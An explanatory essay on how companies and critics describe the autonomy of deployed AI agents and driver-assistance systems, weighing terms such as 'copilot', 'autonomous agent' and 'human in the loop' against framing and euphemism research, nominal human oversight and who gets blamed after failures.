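# Euphemism and framing in how organizations describe the autonomy of deployed AI

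## What the labels say and how a system's autonomy is described

Companies that sell artificial intelligence systems, and organizations that use them, commonly call them "copilots", "assistants", "autonomous agents" or "AI employees", and often reassure people that there is a "human in the loop". These words shape readers' views of a system's autonomy, meaning how far it acts with real effect without a person deciding on or approving the action first. The wording matters more now that companies deploy AI agents, which take actions with tools or software, than it did when chatbots only returned text. Some critics hold that mild names hide what such systems do unsupervised. Defenders answer that "copilot" and "human in the loop" make clear who is responsible. Others think that exaggerated names, or the design of the products themselves, do more damage than euphemism.

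### One invoice agent under four names

Payables Agent is a feature of Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and business-management software. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it does the following without anyone prompting it:

- watches a mailbox that the company has set aside for supplier invoices, and opens the PDFs that arrive;
- extracts the amounts, dates and line items;
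- looks for the supplier in the company's records and suggests an account for each line;
- writes a complete draft invoice.

A person must approve any new supplier record and the conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice. The agent posts nothing to the books by itself, and it stops for help when it cannot identify a supplier or classify a line.

In that FAQ, Microsoft calls the product "an autonomous AI-powered agent" and, further down, a "Copilot feature". DataHaven4Dynamics, a Microsoft partner, reports that Microsoft calls the review step "human-in-the-loop". Stampli, a competing invoice-software company, calls its own tool "your AI employee" in *The Truth About Touchless AP*, which also dismisses invoice processing without any human touch as a myth.

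Each of these names would give a finance director a different impression of Payables Agent. "Autonomous agent" is the most likely to mislead about consequences, because the director might wrongly expect invoices to go straight into the ledger. It does correctly convey that nobody has to start the agent. "Copilot" fits the approval step but does not convey that the software works through as many as 100 emails a day unattended. "AI employee" misleads about judgement. A clerk may remember that the roofer has already sent a bill this month, whereas Microsoft warns that its system cannot understand business context as people can. Researchers have tested the "AI employee" wording in an experiment on how staff check AI work. "Human in the loop" accurately describes the approvals but not how carefully anyone reads the draft, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated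 system's output without adequate checking.

The payments firm Payouts sells a different product. Its sales page, *Your best finance hire never sleeps*, advertises a "digital employee" that "approves what matches your rules". In the page's sample exchange, the agent finds 14 invoices overnight and matches 13 of them to the company's records. It refers the last one, a $12,840 cloud-computing bill that exceeds a $10,000 ceiling, to a member of staff. She approves that bill, and the agent releases the other 13 for payment though nobody in the exchange has looked at them. "Autonomous agent" would be a fair label for this system, but "copilot" would be misleading, and "human in the loop" would be true of only one payment in fourteen. The comparison shows why nobody can judge a label without knowing how the work is divided between the system and people, although an advertisement is poor evidence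 of how a product performs.

### In, on and out of the loop

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" have fairly exact meanings in the debate over military robots. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how much a human is involved. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both under an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do both without human input.

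The terms carry over to office software. A human in the loop must approve an action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system as it acts and can step in. An easy way to tell them apart is to ask whether the work continues when the person is away. It does only with a human on the loop.

Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. It also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but thought oversight useless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The civilian equivalent is nominal oversight, in which a person is assigned to oversee the system but rarely examines or changes what it does. A company with nominal oversight can write "human in the loop" in its brochure without stating anything false.

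Even specialists can use different names for the same arrangement. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that its term "human-on-the-loop weapon" corresponded to "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" in a US policy directive. Both terms mention the human, but only the directive's term includes the word "autonomous".

Business usage is looser still. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) distinguished three meanings technology companies can give the phrase. People may only prompt or instruct the software. The software may hand control back at key moments, as OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator did when it needed a password or payment details. Or people may review the finished work. The first meaning is much weaker than approval before action, because a user who types an instruction and walks away has approved a goal but none of the steps.

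In ordinary use, keeping someone in the loop means keeping them informed. Microsoft (2026) used the phrase this way when announcing Scout, an always-on agent that can arrange meetings and prepare materials "while keeping you in the loop". Someone who knows the technical sense could easily take that as a promise that Scout will ask for approval. Microsoft also wrote in the announcement that sensitive actions "can require" a human to sign off, which describes an available control but does not commit Scout to asking.

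### Levels of autonomy

Loop terms work best for a single action, but an agent may take many actions in one task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the whole working relationship by the role left to the user. Its examples of the five levels all use the same AI model, tools and computer, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

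| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarizes reports on request and offers code completions. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. |
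| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user which literature to pursue. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the sources, the data and the report format. It turns to the user only for a login, an access key or a sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read an activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

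The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from design. A developer can keep a very capable agent at Level 1 by making it wait for the user, or let a modest one run alone at Level 5. "A person approves it" sounds like tight control, but the approver role is only one step below full autonomy, and Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at that level. They think the "copilot" metaphor fits Level 1.

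Payables Agent does not fit neatly on the scale. It works alone and turns to staff for obstacles and sign-offs, which places it around Level 4, but it cannot post an invoice until someone approves it. Microsoft's word "autonomous" is defensible if autonomy is measured by how little the user is involved. For judging the risk of a wrong payment, the relevant measure is how much the agent changes in the accounts without permission, and by that measure it has very little autonomy.

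Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents by what the model controls inside the program. At the lowest level, the model only processes text. At successive levels, it chooses between branches of the program, selects tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people rise as users give up control. Their scale and the five user roles can rank the same agent differently, so theYlabel "Level 4 agent" means little unless the speaker names the scale. For example, a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs, but asks before every run, could rank high on one and low on the other.

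The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers driving automation from 0 to 5 by who drives and who must watch the road. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the system drives under stated conditions and the driver must take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 need no fallback driver, though Level 4 is limited to set conditions. These numbers don't transfer to agents. A Level 2 car steers without waiting for approval, so its driver is on the loop, whereas a Level 2 agent follows a plan that its user has edited. The vehicle levels also don't cover sign-offs on individual actions, which are central to office software.

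### "Copilot", from the cockpit to unattended software

*From copilot to co-existence* (2026), a Making Science Public blog post on the history of the copilot metaphor, uses Merriam-Webster's definition of a copilot as a qualified pilot who "assists or relieves the pilot but is not in command". Under this definition, a copilot can still fly the aircraft, and human copilots do so for long stretches. Final authority belongs to the captain, who is normally in the next seat.

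On 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021), the platform where programmers store and share code, launched GitHub Copilot as an "AI pair programmer" that suggested lines or whole functions as the programmer typed. On 16 March 2023 Microsoft (2023) brought the name to Word, Excel and Outlook with Microsoft 365 Copilot. It told users "you're always in control" and left them to decide what to keep, modify or discard. At launch, both tools typically produced suggestions or drafts, so the name suited them well.

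By 2026 the same brand covered a different kind of work. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), dated 13 March, announced that administrators could drop the human approval that Copilot's coding agent had needed before certain automated workflows could run. GitHub kept approval as the default and warned that these workflows may have access to secrets and repository permissions. On 8 April GitHub (2026) described three permission settings for agents in the code editor Visual Studio Code: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Under Autopilot, then in preview, "agents approve their own actions" and continue until the task is complete. This is a peculiar use of "approve", since no second party is involved and the actions in effect go unapproved.

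GitHub is franker in its manual for the command-line version of Copilot. It likens the normal mode to working with a colleague who does most of the job but checks back periodically, and autopilot mode to handing the job over and asking to hear when it is finished. A user can switch between the two with a keypress. Users who enter autopilot without having granted full permissions see a menu in which "Enable all permissions" is marked "recommended", and GitHub states that full permission includes altering and deleting files. With limited permissions, Copilot cannot use any tool that would need approval. The user can interrupt it or cap the number of steps, which amounts to having a human on the loop if the user keeps watching. GitHub suggests leaving Copilot to implement the plan and checking on it from time to time.

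On 2 June 2026 Microsoft introduced "Autopilots" as the name for a category of always-on agents, the first of which is Scout. The older Copilot brand is still not limited to supervised products. GitHub's 2026 product announcements include Copilot automations that run in the cloud on a schedule and a Copilot code review that can approve a programmer's proposed changes. Microsoft assures office workers who delegate tasks to *Copilot Cowork* that they "stay in control".

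Making Science Public regards this as strategic ambiguity, which lets companies tell investors that the product is capable and tell users and regulators that it is subordinate. The post bases this on its interpretation of a metaphor, without measuring what buyers believed. The companies' pages are partial evidence against it, since GitHub and Microsoft changed the word to "autopilot" for modes that run unattended and described those modes plainly. The umbrella brand is harder to defend, because a manager who learned what "Copilot" meant in 2021 or 2023 could now approve a purchase under that name without realizing that the product can run code unattended.

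### Framing effects, slant and falsehood

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes people's judgement. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the standard demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it.

Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups to choose between two programs. The first group, of 152 people, read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both programs would save 200 people on average, but 72 percent of the group chose the certain option. The second group, of 155, read about the same outcomes as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die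 and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to a general tendency to avoid risk when thinking about gains and accept it when thinking about losses.

The finding has held up well. In *To save or lose?*, Im and Chen (2022) tested a variation of the problem on 102,830 people and found the effect in all 49 countries they examined. Its size was 0.61 on Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions. The original classroom result was considerably larger, at about 1.05 when calculated from the 1981 percentages. However, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble includes both outcomes. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) attributed part of the effect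 to such mismatches. In a 2026 replication with 1,697 participants, DeKay found that the effect persists when the descriptions are matched and complete.

It is unclear how far this applies to product names. The disease problem uses what communication researchers call an equivalence frame, in which the same information appears in different words. "Copilot" and "autonomous agent" don't convey the same information. They are closer to emphasis frames, which, as *Equivalence and emphasis frames* explains, draw attention to different aspects of a subject. Readers may also be right to respond to the choice of word. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that a speaker's choice of frame can carry information even when the frames are logically equivalent. A buyer who reads "copilot" can reasonably infer that the vendor expects someone to supervise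 the product, but the label misleads the buyer if that inference is wrong.

A description can be slanted without being false. "Drafts invoices without any help" and "posts no invoice without your approval" are both true of Payables Agent, and a salesperson could pick either to suit the audience. "Pays your suppliers without review" would be false. Checking the product's settings and records can expose a false claim but not a slanted one. Any harm a slanted description does comes from what readers assume beyond what it says.

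Labels can also understate or overstate a system's autonomy. Understatement usually takes the form of euphemism, and calling the payment-releasing agent a "copilot" would be an example. Critics use the term "autonowashing" for labels that make a vehicle sound more autonomous or capable than it is. Either error could leave a system unchecked, because staff may think the software needs no supervision if its label overstates its autonomy, or that somebody else is already supervising it if the label understates its autonomy. Most experiments so far have tested names that overstate autonomy or make a system sound like a person, so their results may not hold for euphemisms.

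A label distorts risk perception when it makes a reader's beliefs about who checks what, or about likely harm, less accurate. Testing for this requires measuring what readers believe and comparing it with a record of what the system does. Showing that people trust a "copilot" more than an "agent" is not enough, because the extra trust may be deserved. A soft word can even correct a mistake. A finance director who assumed that every AI tool sends payments by itself would be closer to the truth after seeing "copilot" on Payables Agent. Microsoft's phrase about keeping Scout's users "in the loop" distorts if an administrator concludes that the agent waits for approval before booking a meeting, when the organization has not required it to. An administrator who expects to be kept informed has read the phrase correctly.

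## The case that mild labels hide autonomous action

An administrator who takes "keeping you in the loop" as a promise of approval has made one mistake about one product. Critics of mild labels think that such mistakes are common and that organizations benefit from them. They seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but it comes to four premises:

1. A label such as "copilot" or "human in the loop" leads readers to believe that a person decides before anything happens.
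2. In the deployed system, often nobody does.
3. Readers with that false belief take fewer precautions than they otherwise would.
4. The organization gains by sounding safe, while the person it names as overseer takes the blame when something goes wrong.

If all this is true, mild wording makes people misjudge risk, and the organizations best placed to correct it have a reason not to.

Almost all of this case can be tested. Researchers can check readers' beliefs about a system against its records, compare the precautions people take under different labels, and find out who gets blamed after an accident. Surveys can't settle whether that person deserves the blame, which is a moral question. The critics have better evidence about weak oversight and misplaced blame than about what readers believe or how carefully they act.

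### What "human in the loop" leads people to expect

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make the complaint most bluntly in *Humanwashing*. They argue that people increasingly use "human in the loop" to imply that an AI decision system is safe, and that the phrase shouldn't reassure anyone about the systems that dominate today. They coined their title by analogy with "greenwashing", in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. They accept that "human in the loop" suits some settings, but object that indiscriminate use obscures what the human does and what the oversight achieves.

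*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields that gave the human different roles. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorize consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback or labelled data for further training. A vendor whose staff only label data could therefore truthfully claim to have a human in the loop, while the buyer assumes that someone authorizes each action.

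Some products act without prior approval, including GitHub's Autopilot mode and the Payouts agent that released 13 payments nobody had looked at. It is unclear how common this is. Gurtu (2026), in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, wrote that most vendors ship "a dashboard a human could theoretically check" with a system that moves too fast for anyone to monitor, but gave no figures. Gurtu is chief executive of Airrived and presents the company's approach to governing agents as a better example.

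By contrast, the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, though many expected a shift towards humans on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. In a defence-surveillance case, national law ruled out that shift for lethal decisions.

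The claim that "often nobody does" is therefore too strong for cautious industries now, but it may become accurate. A label is most likely to become misleading during the change these practitioners expect, because a brochure that was accurate when staff approved every action can still be in use after the approvals stop.

Critics can also fall back on the weaker claim that somebody does click "approve" but the oversight is only nominal. Much of their best evidence concerns this weaker claim.

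### The psychology of euphemism

The idea that soft words weaken people's restraint comes from research on how ordinary people bring themselves to do terrible things. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people normally keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them. Moral disengagement means switching off this self-condemnation. People can do this by finding a worthy purpose for the harm, playing down its effects, passing responsibility to an authority or dehumanizing the victims. They can also give the harmful act a nicer name, which Bandura called euphemistic labelling.

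Bandura described several ways of doing this:

- **Sanitizing words.** Soldiers "waste" people instead of killing them, and the nuclear industry has called an explosion an "energetic disassembly".
- **Sentences without a responsible person.** Harm appears to be the work of nameless forces, or even of an object. One driver told police that a telephone pole had been approaching and had struck the car.
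- **Jargon from a respectable activity.** The conspirators in Richard Nixon's administration called themselves "team players" with a "game plan".

"Copilot" most resembles the example of borrowed jargon, since the word comes from a profession known for training and discipline. "The agent approved the payment" is closer to the telephone pole example, because it leaves out the manager who set the spending limit and switched off the approvals.

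Bandura cited a 1975 experiment by Diener and colleagues, in which people behaved much more cruelly when assaultive acts had sanitized names than when the experimenters called them aggression. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) applied the theory to industries whose products or production methods damage health, using their internal documents and public statements. It lists sanitizing harmful activities and displacing responsibility among the ways companies can escape self-censure.

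Bandura's theory is about people who take part in harm and want to feel better about it. It could apply to a manager who calls an agent a copilot despite knowing that nobody reviews its work. It is less useful for understanding a customer who doesn't know the reviews are missing.

For that customer, the more relevant research is by Walker, Turpin and colleagues, in *Controlling the narrative*, which the journal *Cognition* published in 2021. They ran four studies with 1,906 US residents, who read short statements about people's actions. Each statement contained either an agreeable term or a disagreeable one, so that Emily worked at "a meat processing plant" or at "a slaughterhouse". Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, describes what the participants had to judge:

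| Study | What participants judged |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Whether they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was strictly a lie |
| 3 | How trustworthy and moral the speaker was, and how much criticism the speaker deserved |
| 4 | Whether they agreed with the action, with some participants also receiving facts about the event |

Participants judged actions more favourably when the wording was agreeable. Extra facts reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Participants also considered both kinds of wording largely truthful, and rated the speakers as considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. A euphemism can thus have some of the effect of a lie with much less damage to the speaker's reputation. This makes the critics' argument plausible as an account of corporate behaviour. A company that falsely claimed a person reviewed every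 payment could be caught lying, but it would have very little to retract if it had only called the system a "copilot".

A label can affect how people react even when they have the same facts. Ohio University (2019) reported five experiments in which both liberals and conservatives reacted more negatively to "torture" than to "enhanced interrogation", although the descriptions were identical. A frank product manual might therefore not fully undo the effect of a soothing name, even for the minority of buyers who read it.

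Soft wording may also bring social rewards. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) reports eight experiments with 4,828 people in all. In some of the experiments, political partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's vocabulary more than speakers who described the same events neutrally. People in an organization enthusiastic about AI might favour colleagues who say "copilot" for similar reasons, though the experiments covered only politics.

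This evidence does not yet show that a mild label makes people careless with software. Walker and colleagues measured approval of an action, and none of their participants had to set permissions or check an invoice. The events were fictional and the speaker was unknown, which Walker acknowledged as a limitation. A software buyer knows that the label comes from someone selling the product, and may trust it less for that reason.

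The comparison is also weak because "slaughterhouse" is unpleasant in a way that "autonomous agent" isn't, and vendors use "autonomous" as a selling point. If "copilot" misleads people, it probably does so more by giving them a wrong idea of who decides than by hiding something distasteful. Correcting that factual mistake by stating clearly which actions need approval might be easier than changing someone's feelings about torture.

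### Who takes the blame

Cars have crumple zones that absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can play a similar role for automated systems, except that they protect the technology instead of the people. When a complex system fails, the nearest operator bears the moral and legal responsibility despite having had only limited control, and the technology's reputation is preserved.

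One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings the autopilot could not work, so the aircraft switched primary control to the pilots and turned off the computer's usual protection against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pointing it down.

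The design of the aircraft made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The angle of the wings became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

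French investigators attributed the crash to several factors, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training and responses. American news outlets began their coverage with the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish contrasted this with the promises made for an earlier Airbus, the A320. In 1986 a newspaper quoted an aviation expert who said the plane would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". US regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, so the crew was the only part of the system that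 could have failed.

The same thing could happen in an accounts department. If one of the 13 payments the Payouts agent released turned out to be fraudulent, the woman who approved the cloud-computing bill would be the only employee whose name was connected with it. Elish gives a similar example, Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers "sign off" by clicking the turn signal before a car in autonomous mode changes lanes. The click gives the driver a real veto, but it also makes the driver the person who authorized the manoeuvre, even if there was little time to judge it.

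Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands in a particular way. The harm came to light slowly, and by the time the press reported it, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Elish concluded that moral crumple zones are more likely right after a highly publicized accident, when people want an explanation and the operator is the obvious candidate. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and did not set out to explain legal liability. Elish also did not think that anyone has to plan a moral crumple zone. An organization can benefit from one it never meant to create, so critics don't need to show that the people who chose a product's name were cynical.

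Wording can also obscure who is responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to phrases such as "AI makes a decision" because they draw attention away from the people who chose the data, set the thresholds and deployed the system. These phrases make software sound more independent than it is, so the commentary supports the critics' concern about accountability but not their claim that mild labels cause the problem.

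### How a promise of oversight can justify a bad tool

Green (2021) made a related argument about law and public administration in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input.

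Green argued that none of these approaches protects reliably. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a reviewer who rubber-stamps the results. Officials with real discretion often follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Requirements for "meaningful" input usually mean reviewers must understand the system, weigh all the relevant information and be free to disagree. But explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The job is also inherently difficult, because agencies tend to adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

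Green's more distinctive claim is that oversight that fails in this way is worse than useless. When officials worry that a tool is too inaccurate or rigid to make decisions alone, they allow it on the condition that a person has the final say. That person cannot reliably correct the tool, so the original problem remains, but officials no longer treat it as a reason not to use the tool. Green thinks an agency in this position should improve the tool or stop using it.

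Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*, which concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again within two years. The court knew of concerns about the program's accuracy and bias, but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green found this incoherent because the scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences.

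Austria's Public Employment Service provides the closest parallel to a mild product label. It uses an algorithm to inform decisions about what help jobseekers receive, and has praised the algorithm as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, it described the same algorithm as only a "second opinion" that needed human review. Green observed that describing an algorithm in both ways lets an agency take credit for the technology when things go well and blame its staff when they don't.

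Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The system's vendors blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and insisted that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green agreed that the officers should have investigated properly, but held the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to put such a tool into use.

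Green's documents show clearly that governments and courts offered human oversight as a safeguard. They are weaker evidence that the safeguard changed anyone's mind, because some of these agencies might have adopted the same tools without it. Green also accepted that oversight could improve, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. An evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors. Green proposed that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works and win public approval before using a tool.

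Most of these tools advised a person who then made the decision, so they were less autonomous than today's AI agents. That arguably strengthens Green's point, because if judges and police officers struggle to correct one recommendation about one person, an employee supervising an agent through a long series of actions is unlikely to do better.

### Is "Copilot" just a brand name?

A defender of the labels can reply that people don't take brand names literally. Few people think of fruit when they buy an Apple computer, and by now "Copilot" may simply mean "Microsoft's AI". If so, the name doesn't shape what people believe about who decides, and the critics' argument fails because it assumes that it does.

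The use of "copilot" is good evidence for this view. In April 2026, *How Many Products Does Microsoft Have Named 'Copilot'?* (Clark, 2026) reported that Tey Bannerman had counted 80 products and features with the name, including a keyboard key and a category of laptops, and that the count was still rising. Clark thought the name now meant little more than "has AI". The ordinary meaning of the word may be changing too. Making Science Public reported that in June 2026 the first three example sentences under the aviation definition of "copilot" in Merriam-Webster's online dictionary were about AI. People who first meet the word in software might never think of a cockpit.

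Critics can answer that the companies still rely on the literal meaning of "copilot" when it suits them. Microsoft uses it when promising users control, and GitHub's switch to "autopilot" for unattended work would have been odd if "copilot" no longer meant anything. The strategic ambiguity that Making Science Public describes also depends on the literal meaning surviving alongside looser ones such as "companion" and "partner".

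They can add that an uninformative name also causes problems. Clark, who co-wrote a book on designing AI products, distinguishes copilots, which support people throughout an activity, from agents, to which people delegate. The distinction helps anyone deciding how closely to supervise a product, but a buyer can't tell which kind a product is from a name that covers both.

This reply supports only part of the argument. A name with no information about supervision may leave buyers ignorant, but it doesn't give them false confidence, and a buyer who knows that the name is uninformative has a reason to check the settings. To show that "Copilot" misleads, critics would need evidence that people who see the name expect to approve actions that the product takes by itself. Critics have a stronger case against "human in the loop", because it isn't a brand name and a buyer who reads it in a sales brochure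 has good reason to take it as a description of how the product works.

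## The case that "copilot" and "human in the loop" state who is responsible

Microsoft's explanation of the name "Copilot" is mostly about what users ought to do. In an interview with Inskeep (2023), *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*, Nadella said the "one big design decision" was to treat the software "as a copilot, not as an autopilot". People should regard its output as a first draft, he said, because "humans have to do their job too". Inskeep had just seen why this matters when Bing, Microsoft's search engine, credited Nadella with a book of poems that does not exist.

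Someone who defends the name on these grounds can accept much of what critics say about unread approvals. In their view, a user who passes on a draft without reading it has neglected the role the name describes, but nobody has been misled by the name.

### Why Microsoft and GitHub chose "copilot"

In Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, Dohmke recalled that a GitHub developer had suggested the name "Copilot" with his boss, a hobby pilot, in mind. GitHub talked about responsibility when it presented the product to programmers. In 2022 it advised them to test, review and vet the code Copilot suggested, and told them "you are always in charge".

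Microsoft Design's *Behind the design* gives the fullest defence. It states that "Copilot isn't an autopilot" and needs human oversight because its answers may be wrong. Users who get more control also take on more responsibility, so the designers wanted them to have "appropriate trust", which means understanding the technology's limits as well as its abilities. They considered overreliance one of the biggest risks and proposed countering it with "intentional friction", such as asking someone who is about to share a summary whether they have checked the facts. This is good evidence that the designers meant the name seriously, although it describes their plans for the 2023 product, not how users behaved.

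Executives defend "human in the loop" in similar terms. The head of Docusign told Axios that systems "must be built with checkpoints" for human judgement, and a Salesforce executive wrote that people are "steering the ship", though not always rowing the boat. Axios summarized the industry's reassurance as a claim that there will, and must, always be humans in the loop. That claim combines a prediction with a demand, and a reader who mistakes the demand for a fact will believe that somebody is already checking.

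### Tesla and the aircraft autopilot

Tesla has made a similar argument for calling its driver-assistance system "Autopilot". If the name misleads, it does so by overstating the car's autonomy. Wilson's *Tesla Model D's Autopilot* reports that Elon Musk distinguished Autopilot from an "autonomous" car, in which you could fall asleep and wake up at your destination. Musk said Tesla was using "autopilot" as airlines do, and that in an aircraft "the onus is on the pilot" to make sure the autopilot does the right thing.

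Tesla repeated this in 2016, when Germany's transport minister told it to stop using the name in advertising. Its statement, preserved by News Sniffer, described an aircraft autopilot as a support system that works "under the direct supervision of a human pilot". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Germany tells Tesla to stop using ‘Autopilot’ in its sales pitch* (2016), Tesla also said it knew of no German customer who had misunderstood the word, and offered to conduct a survey. The offer was reasonable, because the history of the word can't show what drivers believe.

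The comparison is sound about the pilot's duty. Green Car Reports quotes the US aviation regulator as telling pilots who use an autopilot that they "must maintain vigilance over the system". A pilot writing for InsideEVs pointed out that US crash investigators hold the pilot responsible for the autopilot too, and thought Tesla drivers should accept the same rule.

The circumstances of pilots and drivers are less alike. The InsideEVs article said that pilots always hold back "a sliver of skepticism", and that Tesla and its drivers needed to improve their training. Green Car Reports found aircraft autopilots far more reliable than Tesla's, and said a moment's inattention matters less in the sky because there is so little to hit. Under Tesla's argument, drivers therefore have a pilot's duty without the training and spare time that help pilots perform it.

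Tesla sued after California's vehicle regulator decided in December 2025 that the name was misleading. According to VCPost's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026), the company argues that it tells buyers several times that the car isn't fully autonomous, and that the regulator never showed that anyone had been misled.

### A label as an instruction

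The best version of the defence treats these terms as instructions about what to do rather than descriptions of what happens. "Designated driver", for example, is an instruction to one guest at a party to stay sober. If he drinks anyway, he has broken an agreement, but nobody would accuse his friends of mislabelling him. "Copilot" could likewise be an instruction to the user to act as captain. Evidence that users don't check the AI's work would then show that they are disobeying the instruction, which would call for better training or reminders, not necessarily a new name.

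A modest name might also lead people to check a product's work more carefully than a grand one would. Buyers who infer from "copilot" that they should supervise the product may infer from "autonomous agent" that it can manage alone. If so, adopting the critics' more candid vocabulary could make a company's staff less careful. This is plausible, but the companies' statements include no comparison of how carefully people check the same product under the two names. The experiment that compares an AI "tool" with an AI "employee" is only indirect evidence, because it tests a name that makes software sound like a person.

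The copilot metaphor may also work against its purpose, because a captain can sensibly hand the controls to a human copilot for a while. "Trainee" would probably be a better name if the aim were only to make people check the AI's work, but a product with that name would be much harder to sell.

An instruction also has to reach the person who is supposed to follow it. "Copilot" appears on the user's screen, where it could serve as a reminder. "Human in the loop" often appears in brochures or public statements, whose readers may be buyers, regulators or customers who will never see the system's output. They can only take the phrase as a description of what somebody else does. The defence is therefore much stronger for a name that users see than for an assurance to outsiders.

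### A driver who knew his duty

Defenders are right that people remain responsible even when they fail to look. According to the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, when an automated feature fails and causes a crash, the driver who switched it on gets the ticket unless the car was operating at Level 4 or above. Office workers are in a similar position without any traffic law, since a company that pays a fraudulent invoice loses the money whether or not anyone opened the PDF.

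A fatal crash in Florida shows that knowing who is responsible can reveal little about risk. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records McGee's account that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he had to drive safely while it was on, and that reacting to a stop sign was his job. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, so he could have reacted.

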